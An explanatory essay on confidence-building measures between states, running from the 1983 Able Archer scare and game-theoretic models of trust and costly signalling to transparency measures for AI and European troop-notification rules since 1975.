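# Confidence-building measures for AI: transparency as a way to build trust between states

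## What confidence-building measures are

In November 1983, staff of NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It was part of a larger series of manoeuvres in which 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Commands moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones and exchanged messages that raised forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. These steps were practice, but an alliance preparing a real attack would have taken much the same ones.

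*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published a secret review of the episode that a US presidential advisory board had written in 1990. According to the board, the Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence flights, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and grounded almost all other aircraft for a week. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces in response. The board thought his decision was right but attributed it to instinct, and judged that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

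Miles (2020) disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing that the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack, the supposed source of the panic, was far from working at the time, and that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly. The board had US intelligence files and interviews with American and British officials, so it judged Soviet fear from the outside. Historians still disagree about what Moscow believed, so a general in the middle of the exercise had very little evidence to judge by.

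### The definition and its neighbours

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are meant to give states more information about one another. The standard definition comes from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which keeps a repository of them. UNODA's *Military CBMs* defines them as procedures that states plan in advance to keep fighting from breaking out or getting worse, to ease tension between armed forces and to help countries trust one another. An early example is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, under which European states began to announce large military exercises to one another.

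CBMs are voluntary. A state can adopt one alone, with a single rival or in a large group, and the parties need neither equal strength nor a common view of the danger. They do need a shared wish to avoid escalation, which UNODA treats as a condition of success. UNODA also acknowledges in its list of principles that the number of measures a state takes part in does not correlate with how secure it is.

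Arms control usually means limits on weapons, such as a ceiling on missiles or tanks. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, use the term more broadly and include confidence-building measures (CBMs). They distinguish CBMs, which address what adversaries believe about each other, from other arms control, which addresses what adversaries are able to do. A state can announce every military exercise for ten years without reducing its number of tanks. For that reason, many people in the field expect rivals to agree on CBMs more readily than on limits. Tulliu and Schmalberger report this expectation but warn that nobody can tell in advance whether it will hold in a given case.

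Verification means that another party checks whether a state's declarations are true, for instance by satellite or by sending inspectors. Some CBMs include it, but many do not. Under the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991, states report each year how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they have imported and exported. The purpose, according to UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, is to help determine whether destabilising stocks of arms are building up. No inspectors visit, and the only check is to compare the exports one state reports with the imports another reports, which should match.

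### The security dilemma

Even states with no wish to fight need confidence-building measures. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic statement of the problem, illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a foreign coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers thought it could only be for use against them. They tended to overlook that German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to British ships.

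Fear alone can prevent cooperation that everyone wants. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that his neighbour is about to leave will leave first. If he voices his suspicion, he gives the others a reason to suspect him.

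Applied to states, Jervis's reasoning is that cooperation becomes more likely when it brings greater gains, when cheating brings smaller ones, when being cheated does less harm, or when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. Confidence-building measures work mostly by strengthening that expectation. Some also reduce the harm of being cheated, since a government that can count on hearing about troop movements weeks ahead can more safely wait and see. Formal models of trust have since made this reasoning more exact. Jervis also points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a state that shows everything it has today tells its neighbours little about what its next government will want.

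### Kinds of measure

The UN repository sorts its measures into five families: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraint, training and education, and cooperation and integration. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) drew on these for a list specific to AI, made at a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The AI list leaves out military constraint and training, keeps the other three families, and adds transparency as a separate heading.

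This scheme has four categories. Communication and coordination includes hotlines, named officers to call and advance warning of missile tests. Observation and verification lets states see each other's activities directly, through invitations to military exercises, agreed surveillance flights and missions to check the figures a state has reported. Cooperation and integration covers joint work such as clearing mines, searching for a lost ship or running a research centre. Transparency, for Shoker and colleagues, mainly means documents in which a developer explains what an AI model is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests.

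They concede that the categories overlap. A warning about an exercise, for example, is both a message and a disclosure. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a UNIDIR report with the same title as the workshop's, groups exchanges of data, notifications and visits under transparency, separate from measures of cooperation and constraint. This wider use of the term is more practical because it groups measures by how they work. A transparency measure, then, is a CBM that works by disclosing information, whether through a notification, a declaration, a visit or a shared test result.

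### What transparency may do

UN texts tend to group the benefits of transparency together. The Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda, which Puscas quotes, lists mutual understanding, fewer misperceptions, clearer intentions and a lower risk of war in one sentence. These include at least three separate effects, and a measure can have one without the others.

Disclosure may correct a false belief. A Soviet planner who believed the Able Archer exercise was cover for an attack would have benefited from a credible account of what it involved and when it would end. This works only if the belief is false and the listener trusts the information. If a state really is preparing an attack, honest disclosure will rightly cause alarm. Someone must also notice that there is a false belief to correct. Jones and colleagues report that the 1990 board found US intelligence had failed to do this. US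 analysts knew that their own country would not start a war and assumed that the Kremlin knew it too.

When a state signals its intentions, its willingness to disclose may matter more than the facts it discloses. A week after Able Archer ended, President Reagan wrote in his journal that someone ought to tell the Soviets that nobody in Washington meant to attack them. But a government planning an attack would say the same thing. Assurances are more credible when they come with an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating, which theorists call a costly signal. In 1991 the US president announced, without first negotiating a bargain, that the United States would take part of its nuclear arsenal off alert and stop some modernisation programmes. Tulliu and Schmalberger record that the Soviet Union announced similar steps eight days later.

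The remaining effect is routine contact. UNODA puts great weight on it and holds that understanding grows as states develop and apply joint procedures. Even if the information is dull, officers who have exchanged the same forms for years know whom to call and know what an ordinary year looks like, so they can spot an unusual one. Routine contact is also the effect most easily mistaken for success, since meetings can continue for a long time without changing anyone's plans.

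### Technical forums

Much of this contact takes place in technical forums, which are standing bodies or meetings where specialists (officers, scientists, engineers, testers), rather than political leaders, exchange information. Because their questions are narrow, two naval officers can work out how ships should avoid a collision without conceding anything about who owns the water. Specialists who attend unofficially have even more freedom. Tulliu and Schmalberger explain that such participants do not have to voice their government's policy, so they can try out a wider range of solutions, in the hope that some will be taken up in the official talks. Specialists can also agree on terminology. In 2013 a European security body asked its members to exchange lists of their national cyber terms, and set a common glossary as a longer-term goal, because states without agreed terms risked misunderstanding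 each other.

How much confidence-building measures can achieve depends on politicians. The Arms Control and Regional Security talks brought Israel and Arab states together from 1992, with six plenary sessions and 31 expert meetings in about three years. The participants agreed on voluntary arrangements for giving notice of certain military activities, avoiding incidents at sea, conducting search and rescue, and communicating through a network with a planned hub in Cairo. The talks stopped in the autumn of 1995 because the governments could not agree on how to take up a regional zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, a dispute that more expert meetings could not have settled.

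### AI as an object of confidence-building

Most current worry between states about AI concerns foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and users can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will give usable help with building a weapon when a tester presses it. Testing matters more for these models than for a tank or a ship because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, it is not obvious what a model can do once its training is over, and new capabilities often come to light only in later testing. Governments can disclose a model's capabilities only after someone has measured them.

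One concern is accidents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper that preceded the longer UNIDIR report, gives examples of a system sending equipment to the wrong troops, mistaking civilian buses for military vehicles, or steering a drone into a neighbour's airspace. The harm depends heavily on timing, because a stray drone that would lead to a complaint when relations are calm may do far more damage when two countries are already close to fighting.

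People also misread machines, which can lead them to misread one another. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the aircraft as military and later corrected this, but the crew kept relying on the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian but said nothing because he trusted the system over his own judgment. With more capable software in the chain of command, the government attacked may be unable to tell whether a strike was ordered or was caused by a malfunction or an operator's mistake. Cyber security has a related problem. *Cyber Confidence Building Measures*, from the European think tank interface, attributes part of the risk of unintended escalation to the difficulty of establishing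 who was behind an incident.

An AI race is another example of the security dilemma. A government that believes its rival is ahead has a reason to deploy systems before they are ready, and its haste gives the rival the same reason. Puscas warns that talk of an "AI arms race" makes this worse by encouraging secrecy and premature deployment.

All of this seems to call for transparency, but AI is unusually hard to make transparent because it is software. States can watch missiles, ships and explosions from a distance with satellites, radar and seismic stations. An AI model, however, is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and the outside of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are training. Shoker and colleagues note that efforts to detect misuse have therefore concentrated on hardware, chiefly advanced chips, and they doubt that this will be enough.

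AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. The same model can summarise reports for an insurance company or intelligence for a general staff. This makes "military AI" hard to count the way one counts warships, and talks restricted to weapons miss much of what matters. Shoker and colleagues observe that the UN discussions on autonomous weapons leave out generative AI, though it can influence a conflict without being a weapon. Disclosure is also risky, because test results detailed enough to reassure a rival may show that rival where a system breaks or how to catch up. This transparency–security trade-off exists for every military technology. Shoker and colleagues consider it somewhat easier to manage for AI because safety research is partly separate from performance research, so developers can share tests and safeguards while withholding the methods that make a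 model stronger.

Companies, not states, build most of the models in question. An army owns its tanks and can decide to show them, but the knowledge of what a frontier model can do is usually held by a firm with competitors, customers and trade secrets to protect. A government that wants to reassure another government must first get that knowledge from the firm, and the other side can't easily tell how much of it the first government obtained.

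## When disclosure makes a rival more trusting

In his quantitative version of the stag hunt, the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A disclosure can lead to cooperation if it raises that probability enough to change what the government receiving it does. The required increase can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

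### The assurance game

Suppose two states could each field a new weapon. A state cooperates by holding the weapon back and defects by fielding it. The table shows what one of them gets from each combination of choices, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The game follows Kydd's, but the numbers are only illustrative.

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The state cooperates | 4 | 0 |
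| The state defects | 3 | 2 |

Theorists call this an assurance game. The state likes mutual restraint best, even better than fielding the weapon while its rival holds back, so it has no reason to defect out of greed. It may still defect out of fear, because it gets a payoff of 0 if it holds back alone.

Now suppose the state doesn't know whether its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival has the same preferences as the state in the table and will cooperate. An untrustworthy one would rather exploit than cooperate and will defect. Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. Holding back brings the state 4p on average, and fielding the weapon brings 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. A state that thinks the odds are even will arm, and so will an equally peaceful neighbour who reasons the same way, though neither has made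 a mistake.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If early warning of the rival's deployment raises the worst payoff from 0 to 1, the state needs to be only 50 per cent sure. If the payoff from exploiting the other side rises from 3 to 3.5, the state must be 80 per cent sure. So a measure can help by making a mistake about the rival less dangerous, even if neither state changes its opinion of the other.

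Even a trustworthy rival may not always cooperate, because it has the same worry. Suppose it refrains from arming only 80 per cent of the time. A state that is 75 per cent sure the rival is trustworthy then expects cooperation with a probability of 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. This is below the threshold of 2/3, so the state arms. Reassuring one side is therefore not always enough, which is one reason states usually want disclosures to be mutual.

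### What a disclosure adds

Take a state that starts with even odds, p = 0.5, and then receives a disclosure from its rival, such as a list of the weapons it is testing. How much should the state's belief change? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the answer depend on how often each kind of rival would disclose. Suppose trustworthy states do so with probability 0.9 and untrustworthy ones with probability x. After a disclosure, the probability that the rival is trustworthy is

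0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × x).

If untrustworthy states disclose as often as trustworthy ones, x is 0.9 and the probability that the rival is trustworthy stays at 0.5, so the state learns nothing about its rival's intentions from the document. If x is 0.3, the probability rises to 0.75, which is above 2/3, so the state cooperates. The break-even value of x is 0.45, so the state will still arm unless untrustworthy states disclose less than half as often as trustworthy ones.

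Silence is also informative. When x is 0.3, a rival that discloses nothing has only a 0.125 probability of being trustworthy, because seven in ten untrustworthy states stay silent and only one in ten trustworthy states does. Once disclosure is well established, a state that stops giving notice will therefore cause alarm, even if it stopped for an administrative reason.

Disclosure leaves trust unchanged on average. In the example, the state receives a disclosure 60 per cent of the time, which raises its trust to 0.75, and receives none 40 per cent of the time, which lowers its trust to 0.125. The average is 0.5, where it began. This holds for any evidence that a rational observer interprets correctly, because a signal that could only be good news would carry no information. Disclosure still increases cooperation. The state would always have armed if disclosure were impossible, but now it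 holds back 60 per cent of the time. It is right to do so in three-quarters of those cases, and the rival exploits it in the rest, so an informative measure still leaves some risk.

A transparency measure that is enough to bring about cooperation between wary states may achieve nothing between states that deeply distrust each other. If a state starts out only 20 per cent sure that its rival is trustworthy, disclosure will persuade it to cooperate only if trustworthy rivals disclose more than eight times as often as untrustworthy ones. If trustworthy states still disclose with probability 0.9, then x, the probability that an untrustworthy state discloses, must be below about 0.11.

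### Cheap talk and checks

Disclosure can make a rival more trusting only if an untrustworthy state has some reason to disclose less often. It has no reason to withhold a mere statement of peaceful intent, which game theorists call cheap talk because a state gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) modelled the security dilemma and concluded that communication could not overcome it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, object that this model allows only cheap talk, so little can be inferred from it about states that can signal by giving something up.

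However, a large sacrifice alone does not make a signal credible. Suppose an untrustworthy state gets 4 from exploiting a trusting neighbour and 2 when both defect. Winning the neighbour's trust is then worth 2 to it. Trust is also worth 2 to a trustworthy state, since it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation. If disclosure lowers both states' payoffs by the same amount, it cannot separate them, because both will disclose when the loss is below 2 and neither will when it is above 2. But suppose the trustworthy state loses only 0.5 by disclosing, because it has little to hide, while the untrustworthy one loses 3, because disclosure would expose its preparations for an attack. Then only the trustworthy state will disclose. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) has a central result of the same form. According to its abstract, trustworthy states can reassure each other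 if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Kydd applied this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced at the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Those divisions would have mattered greatly in an attack on the West, so a leader planning one would have lost far more by withdrawing them than a leader who wanted only to be safe.

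Checks can make a declaration more believable by making it riskier to lie. Suppose a state gains 2 from a false declaration if nobody notices and loses 3 if somebody does. If the probability of detection is d, the state benefits from lying only when 2(1 − d) is greater than 3d, which means d is below 0.4. So a check can deter lying even if it would miss most lies. But without any check, a hostile state can fill in the forms as easily as any other, as the Soviet Union did for its biological weapons programme.

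Some messages are useful even though any state would send them. If a missile goes off course, a peaceful government and an aggressive one both have reason to warn the country in its path, unless the aggressive one is ready to fight immediately. The warning therefore reveals almost nothing about the sender's character, but it can correct the belief that the missile is an attack, which may be enough to prevent retaliation.

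Theory also gives a reason to share such warnings with the other side promptly. In the models of conflict surveyed in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation if they are public and to conflict traps if they are private. If both governments know that the stray missile looked like an attack, the one that fired it can understand why the other has mobilised. If only the other government knows, the one that fired the missile sees an unprovoked mobilisation and may mobilise in turn.

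### Kinds of costly signal, and AI

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory to AI. It sorts costly signals into four kinds by when and how they burden the sender.

A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its AI models before using them. It suffers the embarrassment only if it breaks its word. This works best where opposition parties, the press or allies will notice and object, so the same promise may be more credible from one government than from another.

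Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered. Imbrie and colleagues give the example of large investments in AI testing facilities. The arithmetic above is a reason for some caution about this example, because a state that plans aggression also wants weapons that work and may build the same facilities. The expense then shows that the state is serious about reliability, but not that it is peaceful.

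A signal has instalment costs when the sender commits itself to bearing them in the future, for example by agreeing to lasting verification of its AI systems or to account for how its data centres use their AI chips. Such signals are harder to agree on, but they probably reveal more about intentions, because a state with a secret programme would have to keep hiding it year after year.

Reducible costs are those the sender bears up front but can recover over time. For example, a sender might invest in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect and understand. These models may at first be more expensive or less capable, but later prove easier to repair and sell. Because the sender may recover the money, the signal is easier to afford but is also weaker evidence of good intentions.

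Companies send signals too, and rival states may read them as signals from the company's country. CSET warns that AI companies' motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. Its paper compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, and researchers received it well. It was less successful as a signal of caution, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT about four months earlier and set off a race among its competitors. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a possible early lead in the market, which a company that cared only about winning would have been reluctant to do.

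The comparison also shows that a single disclosure can matter little beside everything else the sender does. A foreign ministry judging American intentions in 2023 would have seen both companies' choices alongside export controls, military budgets and speeches in Congress. Imbrie and colleagues accept that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. They recommend that governments include signals in scenario planning and in crisis exercises with allies and competitors, so that each side learns in advance how the other is likely to interpret them.

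### Starting small, but not too small

A state that fears exploitation can start by cooperating on something less important. Kydd modelled this as a game in two rounds, with smaller stakes in the first. Each state chooses whether to cooperate, sees what the other did, revises its belief about the other and then chooses again. In Yoder and Haynes's version, peaceful and hostile states lose equally when the other side exploits them, but only hostile states gain by exploiting. So only a hostile state gives something up when it cooperates.

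The stakes in the first round determine how much that round reveals. If they are very low, a hostile state will cooperate to look peaceful, then cheat when more is at stake. If they are very high, even a peaceful state won't take the risk. In the range between, peaceful states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so a single cooperative act shows that a state is peaceful. Kydd showed that such a range always exists for rational states. The more they distrust each other, the smaller the opening stakes must be. In his 2005 book he concluded that states which want only security can reassure one another "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

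This contradicts offensive realism, a school of international relations theory whose best-known proponent is John Mearsheimer. Offensive realists hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must prepare for the worst. They argue that a hostile state could fake any signal that a frightened state would dare to send. Kydd replies that the two kinds of state give up different amounts by sending the same signal, so there is always some signal that a frightened state would send and a hostile state would not.

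Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random and made each player "benign" or "hostile". In the second round, benign players earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing if exploited. Hostile players earned $1 for exploiting the other player and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Between rounds, they guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how sure they were. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

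The results supported much of the theory. Benign players made less than 60 per cent of all cooperative moves in the first round when the stakes were lowest, but nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. People noticed, and a cooperative move raised their trust more when more had been at risk. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end in mutual cooperation when the opening stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's reasoning implies.

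Cooperation was far less common than the model predicted. Benign pairs should have cooperated every time in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. When Yoder and Haynes pooled the levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 per cent. The rate peaked at 54 per cent when trust was high. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes. So initial distrust did matter, contrary to Kydd's conclusion.

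Some players were too pessimistic. In situations where a rational benign player would have cooperated in the first round, 43.4 per cent of choices were to defect. When these defectors saw their partner cooperate, their trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated themselves. They also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Defecting cost them money too. In one of the high-trust conditions, opening with defection brought an expected 65 cents, compared with 91 cents for opening with cooperation.

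The players were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes allow that experienced officials might respond more rationally. But the students knew the exact odds that their partner was benign, and they saw for certain whether that partner had cooperated. In diplomacy both are usually in dispute, so it would be optimistic to expect much better results there.

The experiment implies that the CBMs governments agree to most easily are weak evidence of their intentions. These measures, such as a glossary or an annual meeting, have little at stake, so a hostile government would readily join them too. They may be worth having for the practical contact, but a long series of them will not reassure anyone unless the parties eventually agree to something a hostile state would refuse.

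### Hawks and doves

People within a government disagree about the rival. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun studied how such disagreement affects the way people interpret costly signals, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They suspected that people judge a signal's cost for themselves, and accept or dismiss the evidence according to what they already believe about the world. The usual theory instead treats the cost as a property of the signal.

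"The Price of Peace: Motivated Reasoning and Costly Signaling in International Relations" found that costly signals from Iran increased trust more among doves, who needed reassurance least, than among hawks, whose distrust the signals were supposed to reduce. The signals therefore drove opinions further apart.

Rational people who follow Bayes' rule can show the same pattern if they disagree about what a hostile state would do. Suppose a hawk and a dove both start with a 0.5 probability that a rival is trustworthy, and both think a trustworthy state would disclose with probability 0.9. The dove thinks an untrustworthy state would disclose with probability 0.2, while the hawk, who thinks the enemy is more cunning, puts it at 0.7. After the same disclosure, the dove's trust rises to about 0.82 and the hawk's to about 0.56. With the payoffs above, the dove now favours cooperation and the hawk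 still wants to arm. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the gap to motivated scepticism, the habit of holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard, which would widen it further.

The two experiments studied members of the public, who do not set nuclear policy, and concern one country and one agreement. Still, officials probably have some of the same habits, so a government designing a disclosure has to know whom it needs to convince. If sceptical defence officials on the other side control the decision, it helps to work out what they think a deceiver could not show, which may be quite different from what would impress a friendly diplomat.

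### How much a state can afford to show

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming costs them all a great deal, mainly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, describes the danger as the exposure of "other capabilities or targets".

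The observer therefore needs a minimum amount of transparency, and the observed state can accept only up to a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. To continue the earlier example, suppose that cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent, and that inspectors must visit 40 per cent of a country's military sites to achieve this. On each visit they also learn where the site is, how its guards work and what else it contains. If the host would be vulnerable to a surprise attack once inspectors had seen 30 per cent of the sites, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if both sincerely want an agreement.

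Better technology can create a workable range. An instrument that detects the banned weapon and records nothing else might raise the level the host can accept to 60 per cent, and any level between 40 and 60 per cent would then work. More goodwill would not have the same effect unless the host stopped fearing an attack altogether, and it would then have little need for the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the military rivalry of the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN teams needed wide access to prove that Saddam Hussein's government had given up its banned weapons, but the same access could expose the forces that protected him. In January 1999 American officials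 told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover in those teams.

Transparency measures without weapons limits face the same problem in a milder form. The discloser can usually choose what to show, which protects its secrets but weakens the evidence. A state that picks three bases for a foreign visit will pick three that are in order, and the visitors know this. They would learn more if they chose the bases themselves, but so would anyone planning an attack. Secrecy is therefore not proof of bad intentions. A weak but peaceful state may have more reason to hide its forces than a strong and aggressive one, because exposure would do it more harm. In the worked example, the weak state's probability of disclosing would fall below 0.9, and other states' disclosures would become less informative.

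Dual-use technology can narrow the range further. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that dual use alone can't rule out cooperation, since every modern arms control agreement covers something with at least some civilian use. They explain why cooperation is harder for some technologies than for others by two properties of the technology: how easily an observer can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy.

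When military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, an observer needs more intrusive and continuous monitoring to detect a violation, which raises the minimum disclosure an agreement requires. When the technology is widely used, each inspection reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement, such as other weapons or commercial secrets, which lowers the maximum disclosure a state can accept. Cooperation is hardest where both conditions apply. Vaynman and Volpe check the argument across modern weapons technologies and compare nuclear with space weapons in detail. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, fairly rare and separate from most of the economy, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. By contrast, a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also approach to damage it, and armies, banks and telephone companies all depend on satellites.

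AI models seem to have both properties in an extreme form. To tell whether a model was being used for civilian or military work, an inspector would have to see what its users asked it to do. CSET likewise lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the drawbacks of signalling about AI. Disclosure could still be useful, but these problems suggest looking for facts about AI that reassure a rival and are of little use for anything else, which is a narrower task than making AI transparent.

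### Doubts about confidence-building

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argued that diplomats had oversold these measures, which were then among the fastest-growing parts of post-Cold War diplomacy. She warned that the obstacles to meaningful agreements were much greater than supporters admitted. She also argued that confidence-building measures take the same effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states, and can fail in the same ways, but bring far less in return.

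The theory partly supports her view. A measure that requires little sacrifice and that nobody can check should not change a rational rival's mind, and one that could change it is likely to be as hard to negotiate as a limit on weapons. Critics also object that these measures address perceptions but not the causes of a dispute. If two states want the same territory, each may understand the other perfectly and be right to feel threatened. A state that wants to change a border has little reason to help stabilise the existing one. Ministers may also cite a busy programme of meetings as a reason to put off harder talks.

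Part of this can be answered. Notifications are meant to keep a territorial dispute from turning into a war that neither side chose, and few supporters expect them to settle the dispute itself. Correcting one false belief during a crisis may be enough to prevent such a war. Desjardins's comparison also depends on the alternatives. The CBM was a poor choice if governments could have had a treaty limiting weapons for the same effort, but a modest exchange of information may have been the best option available if the treaty would have failed because no level of monitoring was acceptable to both sides.

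Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord raised a more serious objection in 1999, arguing that transparency can make crises worse. According to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article, they examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the 1969 Sino-Soviet border dispute. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. They argued that an open society produces so many statements, from ministers, opposition politicians, generals and newspapers, that foreign leaders can't tell which ones matter and tend to notice the belligerent ones. Publicity also makes it harder for governments to back down quietly.

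If a peaceful country's politicians make threats almost as often as an aggressive country's do, a threat is very weak evidence that a country is aggressive. A frightened listener who treats it as decisive will misjudge the country, and more information of this kind will make the listener more confident but no better informed.

Lord later extended the argument in a book. *The Limits of Transparency*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes a passage in which she writes that information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". She adds that some conflicts reflect real differences of interest rather than misunderstandings, and that disclosure will only make those differences plainer.

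Seven crises are not much evidence, however, and Finel and Lord studied only disputes that had already become crises. If transparency had calmed a dispute early, that dispute would not be among their cases, so the cases can't show how often transparency helps. Their argument also applies more to some kinds of disclosure than to others. They were writing about the openness of whole societies, which produces a lot of noise. A scheduled message from one named officer to another, in a format both sides have agreed, is almost the opposite. Their findings could even be a reason to prefer technical forums to public debate as a channel for reassurance.

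Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* studies this more deliberate kind of disclosure. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, it examines how institutions such as the UN provide transparency and how well this preserves or restores peace. Its cases include UN peacekeeping and the Concert of Europe, the system of meetings by which the great powers managed their relations after Napoleon's defeat. UN observers in buffer zones found it surprisingly hard to tell the two sides much that they did not already know. UN missions helping to rebuild a country did better, because they could use what they knew to refute dangerous rumours. Information helped most where people held a specific false belief and had no trusted source of their own.

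Cooperation fell in the laboratory when trust was low, which suggests that such measures may work only between states that hardly need them. But in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, Egel and Vaynman (2021) look at a broader range of agreements than the American and Russian ones and conclude that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. The two findings can both be true if agreements between enemies depend less on trust than on each side's ability to see for itself what the other is doing. A state that can watch a border by satellite does not need to trust its neighbour. Where it can't watch, much more depends on whether the neighbour's own account would have been hard to fake.

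## Troop notifications and inspections in Europe since 1975

A military exercise can hide preparations for an attack. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it in August. Since 1975 European governments have tried to make exercises less alarming by announcing them in advance and, later, by letting foreigners watch and inspect them.

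The United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and the same 35 states adopted the Stockholm Document in 1986. The Vienna Document followed in 1990. Governments have revised it four times, most recently in 2011. It now applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference.

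| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, as revised in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops (voluntary) | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks (binding) | From 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns, mortars and rocket launchers (binding) |
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them (voluntary) | From 17,000 troops (binding) | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns, mortars and rocket launchers (binding) |
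| Inspections on request | None | Up to three a year in each country (binding) | Up to three a year, plus visits to check reported data (binding) |
| Yearly data on forces | None | None | Units, locations, manpower and major weapons (binding) |

"Binding" here means politically binding. Governments have promised to carry out the measures, but no court can enforce the promise. Because it is not a treaty, governments could also change the rules without a long ratification process.

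### How the rules hardened

*Success or Failure?* (Lachowski and Rotfeld, 2002) describes the Helsinki measures as very modest. The Soviet Union had to announce only those exercises held within 250 kilometres of its European borders, which excluded most of its territory. It had the larger conventional forces and was reluctant to accept any constraint on them. NATO wanted the measures partly as a test of Soviet goodwill.

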